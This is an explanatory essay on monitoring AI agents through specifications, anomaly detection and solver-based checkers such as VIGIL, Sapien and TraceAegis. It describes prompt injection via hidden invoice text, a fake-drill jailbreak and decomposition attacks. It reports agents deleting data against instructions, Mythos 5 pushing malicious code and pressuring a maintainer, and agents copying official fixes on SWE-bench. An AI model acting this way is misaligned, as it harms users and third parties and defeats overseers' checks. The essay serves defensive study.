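# Monitoring AI agents by what they do, without diagnosing why they did it

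## One harmful action, several possible causes

Monitoring an AI agent means checking what it does, during its work or soon afterwards, and raising an alarm or stopping it when it does something it should not. An agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, that runs in a loop and acts through tools such as email, a web browser or a command line. An agent can go wrong because a user wants something harmful, because a stranger has planted instructions in a web page it reads, because the model picked up unwanted aims in training, or because it makes a mistake. People who build monitors disagree about whether a monitor has to identify the cause or can work by watching behaviour alone.

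*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes how the loop runs. At each step the model reads the conversation and produces either text or a tool call, which is a structured request, for example to send a given email to a given address. Software carries out the call and adds the result to the conversation, and the model takes its next step. The trace is the ordered record of the messages, tool calls and tool results from one run. It contains text from many people, because it includes the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever the tools return, including emails and documents from people the user has never met.

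A monitor is a separate system that reads traces. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor by the part of the trace it reads, how often it checks, and the function it uses to turn what it reads into a suspicion score, from 1 to 10 in their experiments. When the score reaches a set threshold, the monitor flags the run and can block it. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that monitors are now commonly language models too. These monitors read the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before it acts), or both. An email full of stolen data can't be recalled, so Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only if it first flags the run after the agent first commits to something harmful and before the tool call that completes the harm. In their traces of agents following planted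 instructions, the median length of this window was two messages.

Taylor and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests leading models before their release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell, from its actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is functioning as intended. According to AISI, effective monitoring can detect when a system makes mistakes, attempts unauthorised actions or pursues an unsanctioned strategy.

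That list mixes descriptions of what an agent did with claims about why it did it. Anyone who knows the agent's permissions can check the trace for an "unauthorised action", but "mistake" and "unsanctioned strategy" also imply something about the cause. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) contains the same mixture. It describes monitoring the company's internal agents for both misalignment and unauthorised behaviour in four layers, which are probes of a model's internal activations, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and, finally, human responders. An overseer who sees a confidential file leave a company may know at once that nobody authorised it and still not know a week later why it happened.

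### Five stories about an email

Suppose a small manufacturer gives an agent access to its shared files and email. An employee in accounts asks it to summarise the month's invoices. The agent opens the invoices, then opens a file containing every supplier's contact and bank account details. It emails the supplier file to an address at an outside bookkeeping firm, then writes the summary. Anyone who has that file can pose as a supplier and ask the manufacturer for money.

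The employee may have wanted this. A friend at the bookkeeping firm might be in on a fraud, and the employee might tell the agent to send the supplier list for the auditor's records. The request looks ordinary, so the agent complies. This is misuse, in which a user has the agent do harm that the user wants. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google DeepMind's safety strategy, similarly defines misuse as a user intentionally instructing the system to take harmful actions against the developer's intent.

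The cause could also be a jailbreak, which is user input that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. For example, an employee asks an agent to send a file of bank details to an outsider, and the agent refuses. The employee tries again, claiming that the request is part of an approved security drill, that the account numbers are fake, and that a refusal would spoil the test. The agent then sends the file.

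The employee may also be innocent. One of the invoices has a line of white text at the bottom instructing whoever processes it to forward the supplier list to the bookkeeping firm for verification, and the person who wrote that line controls the mailbox. The agent reads the line with the rest of the page and, as Pramod and colleagues put it, follows it as though it came from the user. This is prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material the agent reads and the agent obeys them.

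In a case of misalignment, nobody asks the model to send the file anywhere. The model pursues something that neither its developer nor its user intended. For example, training may have consistently rewarded it for answers that look complete. Some invoices lack supplier names, so it sends the whole list to a firm that offers to match them, even though it knows the company forbids this. That knowledge is essential under Shah and colleagues' definition, in which a misaligned system *knowingly* causes harm against the developer's intent.

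An agent that makes an honest mistake does not know that its action will cause harm. The employee asks the agent to email the finished summary to the company's accountants. The agent finds two similar addresses in old correspondence, picks the wrong one, and attaches the supplier file instead of the summary. Shah and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.

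The tool calls in these five stories can be identical, with the same files, order, address and attachment. The stories differ in what the employee typed, the text of an invoice, the model's reasoning and, for the fraud, partly in what the employee was thinking, which no log records. The same calls could also be harmless, if the bookkeeping firm works for the manufacturer and is allowed to have the file. So a monitor that reads only the tool calls cannot distinguish the causes, and without some information about what the company allows, it cannot determine whether anything is wrong.

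### Where the causes overlap

The five causes can overlap. One run can be both a jailbreak and misuse, because a jailbreak is a means and misuse is a purpose. This is the case when the employee invents the security drill in order to steal the list. Either can also occur alone. The fraudster with the ordinary-looking request didn't need a jailbreak, and a colleague who talks the agent out of a refusal from curiosity may intend no harm. Shah and colleagues accordingly don't give jailbreaks their own risk area, but treat them as something that safety training must withstand to prevent misuse. Pramod and colleagues study decomposition attacks, which can combine the two. The user splits a harmful goal into innocuous-looking requests, such as listing the suppliers, exporting the list and then mailing the export. The purpose is misuse, and if the model would have refused the whole task, splitting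 it up works as a jailbreak.

The line between misalignment and mistake is harder to draw, because it depends on what the model knew. Shah and colleagues say they use a very expansive notion of knowing. It covers an "instinctive" bias that the model has learned, and even a sincere belief, taught by training, that some harmful action is good. In *Agents can do destructive actions unprompted*, Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells agent security, collects real incidents near this line. One agent deleted the entire database of the company PocketOS while trying to fix mismatched credentials during a routine task. Another emptied the mailbox of a security researcher at Meta, who had told it to confirm before deleting. No outsider had interfered in either case. Whether the second case was a mistake or misalignment depends on whether the agent lost track of the instruction or disregarded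 it. Zenity Labs offers only hypotheses, saying that a definite answer needs the agent's full trace.

Shah and colleagues say that their risk areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". A misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy its weights out of the developer's computers, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They also recognise harms that arise when many people and systems interact and no single agent is at fault. They sort risks by which actor has bad intent because the remedies differ. That is a reason to care about the cause at some point, though not necessarily when the alarm is raised.

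Other work uses the word "misaligned" more loosely. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, applies it to actions that follow an injected instruction, harmful actions that result from faulty reasoning, and even harmless detours such as opening an unrelated application. Many of these actions are not misalignment by Shah and colleagues' definition. A "misalignment monitor" may therefore be designed to detect either bad intent in a model or an agent's departure from its task, which require different evidence.

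In July 2026, during AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, models took unsanctioned actions against real people who had no part in the tests. In the worst instance, Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer into accepting it. AISI first reported what had happened and began tightening its monitoring and its sandboxes, the closed environments in which it runs models. In October, AISI (2026) published a separate investigation of how failures of alignment, meaning that a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits, had contributed. AISI did not have to wait for that investigation before working on containment. It says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

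### The precedent in intrusion detection

Computer security faced a similar difficulty in the 1980s. Operators of shared computers knew that their systems had undiscovered flaws, and that some of the people who could do damage held valid accounts, so password checks would not stop them. As a second defence, the operators had audit logs, which recorded who did what on the computer, but people could not keep up with them. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) estimates that even a site with a couple of dozen users could generate a million audit records a day.

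Intrusion detection grew out of attempts to have software, rather than people, read the logs. *A Historical Perspective*, a textbook chapter, traces the idea to 1980, when James P. Anderson proposed in a technical report for a classified customer that audit records could reveal misuse of computers. In 1985 the US Navy began funding a prototype at SRI, a research institute in California. *IDES* (Lunt, Jagannathan and colleagues, 1988) describes an enhanced version that learned the habits of users and remote machines and flagged departures from them as they occurred, whether an insider or an outsider was responsible.

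Dorothy Denning, who worked on the project, set out its theory in *An Intrusion-Detection Model*, which appeared at a conference in 1986 and in a journal in 1987. Her premise was that anyone who exploits a system's weaknesses has to use the system abnormally, so abnormal patterns in the audit records can reveal the violation. Someone guessing passwords produces a run of failed logins. A thief using a stolen account tends to log in at different hours and open different files from its owner. Detecting these patterns doesn't require a theory of motive. Axelsson's list of what such systems should catch includes outsiders with ready-made attack scripts, intruders using a stolen identity, and insiders who abuse their legitimate privileges. A thief with the right password and a dishonest employee can leave identical entries in the log, much as the five invoice stories leave identical tool calls.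 Denning's premise is an empirical claim, and it fails when an attack looks like normal use.

There are three types of detector. In signature detection, the designer decides in advance what an attack looks like and the system searches for matches. Axelsson writes that it catches known attacks quickly but has trouble with new ones and needs constant updating. Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine. It may catch novel attacks, and also abuses of legitimate privilege that are hard to write rules for. Its particular weakness is that an attacker may gradually train the system to accept illegitimate activity as normal. Specification-based detection, which researchers developed in the 1990s, starts from a written statement of what a program may do and flags anything outside it.

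On the invoice run, a signature detector might search the documents for phrases common in planted instructions. An anomaly detector might flag that this agent has never before emailed an attachment outside the company. A specification might allow the agent to read the folder and answer the employee, but not to send anything to anyone else. Only the signature detector indicates a cause in this example, because a match on planted text is evidence of prompt injection. It would miss the harmful action if any of the other four causes were responsible, because the documents would then contain no planted text.

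The security literature often calls signature detection "misuse detection", which readers from AI safety can easily mistake for detecting malicious users. Anderson used "misuse" in its everyday sense, for improper use of a computer. Later writers used it for the technique of matching known attack patterns, regardless of who is behind the attack. In AI safety, "misuse" usually refers to a user's harmful purpose, but Pramod and colleagues also use "misuse monitoring" to cover prompt injection, where the user is the victim. Axelsson's term, "signature detection", avoids this ambiguity.

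Four quantities describe how well a detector of any family works. For agents it is convenient to count in runs.

- The **detection rate** is the share of bad runs that raise an alarm.
- The **false alarm rate** is the share of good runs that raise an alarm.
- The **base rate** is the share of all runs that are bad. It depends on who uses and who attacks the agent, and a test set with many attacks in it gives no idea of it.
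- **Precision** is the share of alarms that are true. Axelsson calls it the Bayesian detection rate, and when bad runs are rare it can be poor even for a monitor that does well on the detection and false alarm rates.

None of these refers to a cause, but all depend on what counts as a bad run. If the manufacturer scores its monitor on misalignment alone, an alarm about the injected invoice counts as false, even though the agent really was sending out the supplier file. If a bad run is any run in which the agent sends the file somewhere the company does not allow, the same alarm is correct.

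Proposals for monitoring agents differ on how far a monitor should try to identify the cause of a harmful action. Advocates of behavioural specification would write rules for what the agent may, must and must not do, and flag any trace that breaks them. Advocates of anomaly detection would learn the agent's normal behaviour from past traces and flag departures from it. Both would flag the behaviour whatever its cause. Advocates of diagnosis hold that a monitor, or the people who run it, must establish whether the user, an outsider, the model or plain error produced the behaviour, because an alarm that doesn't identify the cause is too weak a basis for deciding what to do.

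## The case for written specifications of permitted behaviour

Written specifications for monitoring grew out of work on Unix programs that run with more authority than the people who start them. For example, a user who changes a password runs a program that can write to the system's password file, which the user can't edit directly. An attacker who finds a flaw in that program can use its authority. But changing a password doesn't require the program to open a network connection or start a command shell, so an operator who sees it do one of these things can tell that something is wrong without knowing which flaw an attacker used, or even whether there was an attacker.

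The proposal is to write down what the agent is permitted to do and flag everything else. This requires no examples of attacks and no record of past behaviour, and permitted actions don't raise an alarm, however unusual they are.

### Specifications for Unix programs

Calvin Ko, Manfred Ruschitzka and Karl Levitt developed this approach in *Execution Monitoring of Security-Critical Programs in Distributed Systems* (1997). They wrote specifications for 15 Unix programs that run with administrator privileges, and built a monitor that checked the audit records against the specifications as the programs ran.

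One of their examples was rdist, which keeps copies of files identical across several machines. To update a file, rdist writes the new version to a temporary file and then sets that file's owner and permissions. In the moment between these steps, an attacker could replace the temporary file with a link to a system program. Rdist would then change the permissions of the system program, which could give the attacker control of the machine. In simplified English, the specification for rdist includes these rules:

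- It may read a file only if every user may read that file or rdist created it.
- It may change a file's owner or permissions only if rdist created that file.

Neither rule mentions links or timing. The attack still breaks the second rule, because the system program is not a file that rdist created. An attack through any other flaw with the same effect would break it too, so a specification can catch attacks that its writer never thought of.

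Writing such rules by hand takes expertise. David Wagner and Drew Dean, in *Intrusion Detection via Static Analysis* (2001), derived them automatically from the program's source code. Their tool built a model of the system calls (requests to the operating system, such as to open a file) that the program could make. The simplest model listed every call in the code. More precise models also captured the order of the calls by following the possible paths through the program. At run time, a monitor compared the program's actual calls with the model and raised an alarm when they did not match.

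This method produces no false alarms because the model includes every sequence of calls that the program can make. When the analysis can't tell which branch the program will take, it includes both, so the model may also permit sequences that the program would never make. If a sequence is missing from the model, something other than the original code must be running, such as instructions that an attacker has slipped into the program's memory. This is guaranteed only if the source matches the running program and the program does nothing the analysis can't represent, such as generating new code as it runs. The most precise model was too slow for practical use on some programs.

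However, source code describes what a program does, which may differ from what it ought to be allowed to do. In the attack on rdist, the program makes its usual calls in their usual order, so checking it against a model of its source would probably not reveal the attack. The method is almost useless for an agent, whose source is a loop that carries out whatever tool call the language model produces. An analysis of that loop would permit any available tool, in any order, with any arguments, so someone has to write the agent's specification or get a model to write it.

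### What a run-time monitor can enforce

A monitor that only watches a program run can't enforce every rule. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered monitors that observe a program's steps so far and stop it when it is about to break a rule. These monitors have no information about future steps or about what the program would have done in other circumstances. He proved that such a monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy is a *safety property*, a requirement that some bad thing never happens.

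Let G be the set of acceptable executions. G is a safety property if, for every execution σ outside G, there is some step i after which no continuation is acceptable:

σ ∉ G ⇒ ∃i ∀τ: σ[..i]τ ∉ G

Here σ[..i] is the first i steps of σ, and τ is anything that might follow them. So every violation becomes visible after a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can repair it. Basin (2012) gives the example of access rules that depend on what a program has already done. The definition does not refer to why the program did anything.

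Schneider illustrates the idea with a policy that a program may not send a message after reading a file. A monitor for this policy needs only two states, "has read no file" and "has read a file", and in the second state it blocks any attempt to send. If the manufacturer in the invoice example adopted this rule, the agent couldn't email out the supplier file, but it also couldn't email the finished summary, since it has to read the invoices first. A monitor can always enforce a stricter rule than the one its owner wants, but it then blocks some acceptable runs.

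"The agent must eventually deliver the summary" is not a safety property, because an agent that hasn't delivered it yet still might. Adding a deadline makes it one. Schneider makes the same point about guarantees of access to a resource, which become safety properties once they include a maximum waiting time.

Rules about the flow of information are harder to enforce. Suppose the manufacturer wants to ensure that suppliers' bank details don't influence any email that leaves the company. A monitor can't check this from one trace, because it depends on what the email would have contained if the details had been different. The manufacturer would have to settle for a cruder rule, such as forbidding outside email once the agent has opened the supplier file. Monitors that can insert or suppress actions, as well as stop a run, can enforce somewhat more than safety properties, but most monitors for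 agents work within Schneider's limits.

### How VIGIL checks an agent's trace

*VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) monitors agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools for a particular kind of work. A skill's documentation often contains rules, such as asking for confirmation before deleting something. Normally nothing enforces these rules, and the operator trusts the agent to follow them. VIGIL turns them into checks on the agent's trace.

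The main example is a recorded run in which an agent looks for moving objects in dashcam video. The camera moves with the car, so the agent first estimates the camera's motion and stores it as a transform, M. It then uses M to line up successive frames and marks whatever still moves in a "mask". In a self-driving car, the planning software would rely on this mask to avoid pedestrians. The rules require the agent to validate intermediate results such as M before using them. The agent checked the format of the finished mask but never checked M, so it broke the rules even though each tool call looked acceptable by itself.

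VIGIL first converts the tool calls into typed events. An agent might read a file through a shell command or a dedicated tool, and VIGIL records both as the same kind of event. Each event contains an action, its named arguments, whether it succeeded, and a limited amount of its output. In the dashcam run, event 3 outputs M, and event 5 warps a video frame using M as its "transform" argument. VIGIL also records the order of the events and treats the record as complete, so if no recorded event validates M, it counts M as never validated.

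Next, a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, translates the skill's documentation into a small formal language. The language has six basic forms. A rule can forbid an action, or require one action before another, after another, or within a certain number of steps of another. It can also require the agent to resolve a problem by the end of the run, or forbid an action until some other event has occurred. "Validate before use" has the form that requires one action before another:

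`prec(warp_frame with transform = x, validate with target = x)`

The variable x requires both actions to involve the same object. Without it, an agent could satisfy the rule by validating something irrelevant. Ordinary code then checks that the drafted rule uses only terms that VIGIL can match to the run. The language model has no part in deciding whether the agent broke the rule.

VIGIL makes that decision with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. It gives the solver the facts of the run and the condition that the rule places on each event. For event 5, the condition is that if the event warps a frame using M, some earlier event must have validated M. The facts include the warp but no validation, so the statements contradict each other and the solver reports a violation. VIGIL makes one such query for each rule.

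The solver also returns a minimal set of conditions that conflict with the facts. Here the set contains only the condition on event 5, so VIGIL identifies event 5 as the offending call. If it is monitoring the run live, it can block that call before it takes effect. It can't check rules that require a later action until the run ends, which is consistent with Schneider's analysis.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 runs that they had labelled by hand, of which 72 broke a rule and 80 did not. VIGIL flagged 69 of the runs that broke a rule, a detection rate of 95.8%. It also flagged 8 of the runs that did not, a false alarm rate of 10%, and its precision was 89.6%. They gave the same rules and traces to three other monitors.

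| Monitor | Bad runs flagged (of 72) | Good runs flagged (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reading the whole trace | 48 | 5 |
| Progent, a list of permitted calls | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec, rules that certain actions trigger | 34 | 12 |

The language model had slightly fewer false alarms than VIGIL but missed 24 violations. VIGIL's advantage comes largely from tracking the order of events and which specific items they involve. When Li and colleagues removed the arguments from its events, so that an event showed that the agent had read a file but not which one, its detection rate fell to 63.9%. The two performed almost equally on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injection where a single call often reveals the violation. VIGIL caught 298 of 300 bad runs with 35 false alarms, and the language model caught 297 with 34.

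The labelled set favoured this kind of monitor. Li and colleagues left out runs where the specification was ambiguous or the trace lacked the evidence to show whether the agent had broken a rule, so the results apply only to clear rules with visible violations. Nearly half of the labelled runs were bad. At a lower, more realistic base rate, the same false alarm rate would mean much lower precision.

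The researchers also ran VIGIL on 216 executions of skills distributed by companies such as NVIDIA, Databricks and Cloudflare, with harmless stand-ins for external programs. It raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 as violations. In one case, a Databricks skill required the agent to stop if its command-line tool was out of date, but the agent carried on after the version check did not return an acceptable version. In another, an agent overwrote a file despite a Microsoft skill's instruction never to do so. One of NVIDIA's skills placed no limit on retries, and the agent kept resubmitting expensive computing jobs after they failed. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

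VIGIL is good evidence for monitoring without diagnosis. Li and colleagues designed it to stop attackers who plant instructions in what an agent reads, but it also caught violations in distributed skills without modification. After the alarm, the researchers traced these violations to agents that neglected rules and to documents that were incomplete or contradictory.

### One rule for the invoice agent

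The manufacturer could write a similar rule for its own agent. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, describe Agent-C, a system whose language suits standing company policies. Its rules can require one call before another (Before), after another (After), or a particular sequence of calls (Seq). They can also restrict every use of a tool (Forall) or require at least one use (Exists). Suppose the company keeps a list of which outside addresses may receive which files, and gives the agent a tool called `check_recipient` for consulting the list but no way to edit it. The rule might be:

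```
before(
  send_email(to=r, attachment=f), True,
  c:check_recipient(address=a, file=g),
  a == r && g == f && output(c) == "approved"
)
```

In English, whenever the agent emails file f to address r, it must already have checked that address and that file and received the answer "approved". If the bookkeeping firm is not on the list, the rule blocks the email in all five versions of the story, whether the employee is a thief, an invoice contains planted instructions, or the agent picked the wrong address. If the firm does work for the manufacturer, the company adds it to the list and the email goes through. The rule doesn't stop the agent from pasting the account numbers into the body of an email. The company could close this gap by requiring approval for every outside recipient, but this would also block some harmless emails.

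Agent-C can also consult records outside the trace. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a customer who asks a shop's agent to send a refund to a different account from the one that paid. The conversation may not show which account paid, so Agent-C looks it up in the shop's database to apply the rule. Agent-C checks each call while the language model is still producing it. If the call would break a rule, Agent-C discards part or all of it and has the model try again. It rejects a call only when no possible continuation would comply, which matches Schneider's definition. An unfulfilled After rule therefore isn't a violation while a later call could still fulfil it.

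On simulated customer service tasks for a shop and an airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policies 77.4% of the time by itself and 100% of the time with Agent-C. With Agent-C, it also completed more tasks within the policy, 75.2% compared with 71.8%, so the rules didn't make the agent less useful. The 100% follows from the design, since Agent-C lets a tool call through only if the solver finds it compatible with the rules, so the result shows that the rules were enforced but doesn't show that they were correct.

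Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, take a different approach, in which a language model writes a new policy for every task. The model sees only the user's request and the documentation of the tools, and it writes the policy before the agent starts work. The policy is like a regular expression, the notation programmers use to search for patterns in text, except that it describes sequences of tool calls. For the request to summarise the month's invoices, it might be:

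`list_files . read_file(path=PREDICATE(is_invoice))*`

The dot means "then" and the star means "any number of times", so the agent may list the files and then read any number of invoices. The policy doesn't include sending email or opening the supplier file, so Sapien would refuse both. This policy is much stricter than the company's standing rule, and nobody had to compile a list of approved recipients.

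Sapien's rules can also depend on what the agent has found out. If the user says "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy can require the agent to read the invoices first, pay only Acme, and pay only an amount that appears on an invoice it has read. VIGIL and Agent-C can express similar connections between calls. Sapien differs most in the origin of its rules, which come from the user's request and expire with the task.

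That difference affects which causes a monitor covers. If a dishonest employee asks the agent to send the supplier list to the bookkeeping firm, Sapien will write a policy that permits it. Tiffany and colleagues say they don't try to judge whether a request is harmful. Sapien can stop an agent that departs from its user's instructions because of an injection, misalignment or a mistake, but it can't stop misuse, because the harmful action is what the user asked for. The company's standing rule would catch the dishonest employee as well. A specification works regardless of the cause only if the person responsible for the harm didn't also set the rules.

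### Agents with open-ended jobs

The Unix argument depended on each program having a narrow job, which many agents don't have. Tiffany and colleagues point out that sending money is correct when the user has asked the agent to refund someone, and theft when the user has asked for an inbox summary. A fixed rule about sending money has to allow both or forbid both. Before a general assistant receives a request, its only purpose is to do what its user asks, which is too vague to check.

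This objection has less force against agents in specialised jobs. The shop in Agent-C's tests, for example, already had written policies on refunds and customer identification. For general assistants, Sapien's approach is to wait until the user makes a request and then specify only that task. Tiffany and colleagues tested this approach by assuming that an attacker fully controlled the agent and could fool any language model that read untrusted text. They then checked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal.

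On AgentDojo, across four language models, Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of 949 combinations of a task and an attack, compared with 83–87% for a simple list of permitted tools for each task. Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks, was harder because the attacks misused tools that the task required. In a full test with one model, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks and the list of tools ruled out 32.4%. Agents under Sapien were modestly less useful, completing between one and five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents with no policy.

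Most of the attacks that got through depended on the content of a permitted action. One test attack tries to make a summary of interview feedback list a rejected job candidate as a "strong hire". The agent has to write the summary somewhere, so a rule about files and tools can't block the false version without also blocking the honest one. Sapien can ask a language model narrow questions, such as whether an email accurately summarises a document, but an attacker may be able to fool that model too.

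Vague requests are also a problem, because a policy for "handle my inbox" has to permit nearly anything an agent might do with an inbox. If the user says "do the tasks on my to-do list", Sapien waits for the agent to fetch the list and then writes the rest of the policy from it. The resulting policy is tighter than one that permits everything, but anyone who can edit the list can influence it. Specification works best when the request is specific and the harm depends on which action the agent takes rather than on the words it writes.

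### The labour and accuracy of rules

Somebody had to understand each of the 15 Unix programs well enough to write its specification. An organisation may now use hundreds of skills, and their publishers keep changing them. Language models now do much of this work. In VIGIL's tests, drafting the rules took about 4 seconds per run, while the solver took 0.27 seconds. Sapien's more elaborate policies took an average of 148 seconds each to write on Toolathlon, where the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. On AgentDojo's short tasks, writing the policy took most of the running time.

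A model can translate a rule only if someone has stated it, and sometimes nobody has. One collection of skills from the security company Trail of Bits covers tools that feed a program random inputs to make it crash. One of these tools maps a huge range of memory addresses without reserving the memory behind them, so the agent must switch off the other tools' memory limits, or the tests may silently miss crashes. The facts behind this rule were scattered across several documents, and none stated the rule itself. Li and colleagues could catch the violation because they supplied the rule themselves, using a warning in another project's documentation.

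Models also make mistakes when they turn instructions into rules. One of VIGIL's false alarms came from a skill that restricted bulk calendar changes. The drafted rule omitted "bulk", so VIGIL flagged an agent for rescheduling a single event. Sapien once produced a policy that required the name used in the user's request, "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". The policy blocked an agent that was doing what the user wanted.

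Formal rules can differ from the English policy they represent, even in carefully chosen examples. The shop's policy in the Agent-C tests lets customers identify themselves by email, or by name and postcode. Kamath and colleagues' example rule for this accepts only email, so it would block some legitimate customers. The policy also allows refunds to an existing gift card, but their example rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card", without checking that the card exists or belongs to the customer. These may be simplifications, and the refund tool may make the missing check itself, but a solver will enforce both rules exactly as written.

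A mistake in a standing rule is easier to fix than a mistake by a language model that judges each trace afresh. A person can find the mistake, correct the text, and expect the correction to hold in every later run. Sapien mostly loses this advantage because it writes a policy for one task and is meant to work without anyone reviewing that policy.

An attacker can also target the model that drafts the rules. Sapien protects this model from planted instructions by showing it only the request and the tool documentation, except where the user has delegated part of the task to another source. VIGIL's drafting model also receives samples of text from the trace, some of which an attacker may have written. To save time, Li and colleagues suggest drafting the rules for each skill once and reusing them, which would also reduce this exposure.

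### Actions that never appear as tool calls

A monitor that checks tool calls can't enforce rules about what happens inside them. In one violation that VIGIL missed, the agent was supposed to check that an archive was intact before deleting the original file. Instead, it ran a script called `secure_archive.py`, which created the archive and immediately deleted the original. The trace showed only that the agent had run a script. VIGIL could also raise false alarms, because it treats anything missing from the trace as something that didn't happen. If a script had performed a required check internally, VIGIL would still have flagged the check as missing.

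The design of the tools therefore limits how precise a rule can be. Tiffany and colleagues contrast a tool that sends money, which takes the recipient and amount as arguments, with one that runs any Python program the agent writes. A simple rule can limit a payment, but predicting what an arbitrary program will do requires much deeper analysis. In their Toolathlon tests, they disabled a tool that ran arbitrary Python programs and required Sapien to restrict which terminal commands the agent could run. An operator can impose the same restrictions on an agent that handles invoices, but a coding agent needs to write and run programs.

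Operators could instead record what a script does at the operating-system level, where Ko and his colleagues did their monitoring. Li and colleagues propose more detailed recording inside the sandbox for this reason. Operating-system records would have shown the deletion inside `secure_archive.py`. To enforce the skill's rule, however, the monitor would also have to identify which of the script's many file operations counted as checking the archive.

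## The case for learning what is normal and flagging departures

A specification can catch attacks its writer never imagined, but only if they end in an action the rules forbid. An agent with a broad job needs broad permissions, and it can do harm without exceeding them. On SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks agents to repair known faults in real software, some agents ran `git log`, which lists a project's recorded changes, found the official repair there and copied it. Programmers use this command constantly, and a rule against it would have seemed odd before anyone saw the exploit. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed one of these actions to Claude Opus 4.6, which rated it "a routine investigation step". The model flagged a problem only after they gave it a report of the exploit.

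Advocates of anomaly detection would instead compare each run with the agent's past behaviour. Suppose the manufacturer in the invoice example has approved the bookkeeping firm to receive any file, so its rule lets the supplier list through. If the agent has summarised invoices 400 times without opening that list, the run in which it opens the list and emails it out still stands out. Nobody has to anticipate the theft or work out whether the employee, an invoice or the model caused it. Data is also plentiful because every run leaves a trace, whereas examples of serious misbehaviour are scarce and each rule takes time to write.

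The argument depends on most past runs being good and on bad runs looking different from them. Both assumptions held up well in early experiments on Unix programs.

### A profile made of system calls

In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996) profiled programs by observing their system calls (requests to the operating system) as they ran. They defined "normal" by which calls follow which within a few steps (short-range correlations). Wagner and Dean later modelled system calls from source code instead.

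A much simplified printing program, for example, makes six calls in a normal run: open, read, write, read, write, close. For each call, the profile lists which calls have come one place later and which have come two places later.

| Call | One place later | Two places later |
|---|---|---|
| open | read | write |
| read | write | read, close |
| write | read, close | write |

Now suppose an attacker gets the program to open a second file and write to it. The calls become open, read, write, open, write, close. A run of L calls, checked up to k places ahead, contains k(L − (k+1)/2) pairs, which here is 2 × (6 − 1.5) = 9. Four of the nine are missing from the table:

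- write, with open one place later
- open, with write one place later
- read, with open two places later
- open, with close two places later

The run therefore scores 4/9, or 44%. The program made only calls that it makes on an ordinary day, but in an unfamiliar order. An operator sets the alarm threshold high enough that an occasional unfamiliar pair, perhaps from a rare error, doesn't raise an alarm.

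In their first experiments, Forrest and colleagues found that profiles of standard Unix programs stayed stable during normal use. The method detected several common intrusions through sendmail, which delivers email, and lpr, which sends files to a printer.

Someone still has to collect the normal runs. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji exercised as many of a program's normal functions as they could and recorded real people using it. The artificial runs contain no intruders, but they omit whatever the testers didn't think to try. The real runs show what people actually do, which may include an unnoticed intrusion.

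A Unix program suits this method because its code can produce only certain sequences of calls. A language model can call its tools in any order, so anyone building a profile of an agent has to pick out the regularities that matter.

### TraceAegis and the order of tools

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on agents with fairly fixed workflows. One agent tells patients which clinic department to visit. It fetches a list of valid symptom keywords, asks a triage tool which departments suit the patient's symptoms, and then gets a checklist from each department. TraceAegis reads only the tool calls and their results, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record. It doesn't use the agent's instructions or reasoning.

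Comparing whole sequences would cause false alarms. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may consult either first. Three departments can be consulted in six orders, all harmless, but the history may contain only one or two of them.

TraceAegis deals with this by sorting the tools into levels. It starts each tool at the earliest position it has held in any past run, then adjusts the levels until they are consistent across all the runs. The keyword tool ends up at level 1, the triage tool at level 2 and the departments at level 3. TraceAegis then cuts each run into units that descend through the levels. The run for the patient with ankle pain becomes two units, one ending at orthopaedics and the other at psychiatry, regardless of which department came first.

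A new run has to pass a check of its structure and then a check of its meaning. It fails the structural check if it contains a unit that hasn't appeared before, such as consulting orthopaedics before reading the symptoms. For the check on meaning, a language model has already turned each past unit into a small rule. If knee pain led to orthopaedics in one run and arm pain did in another, the combined rule accepts either. The model then checks whether the new patient's symptoms resemble those in the rule. An agent that sends someone with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails this check, even though its steps are in a normal order.

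Liu and colleagues built a dataset for the clinic agent and another for an agent that handles purchase requests at a car manufacturer. Each contains 1,300 benign runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs follow an unseen sequence of tools, because of a malicious tool response or a request outside the agent's job. The other half follow a familiar sequence with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

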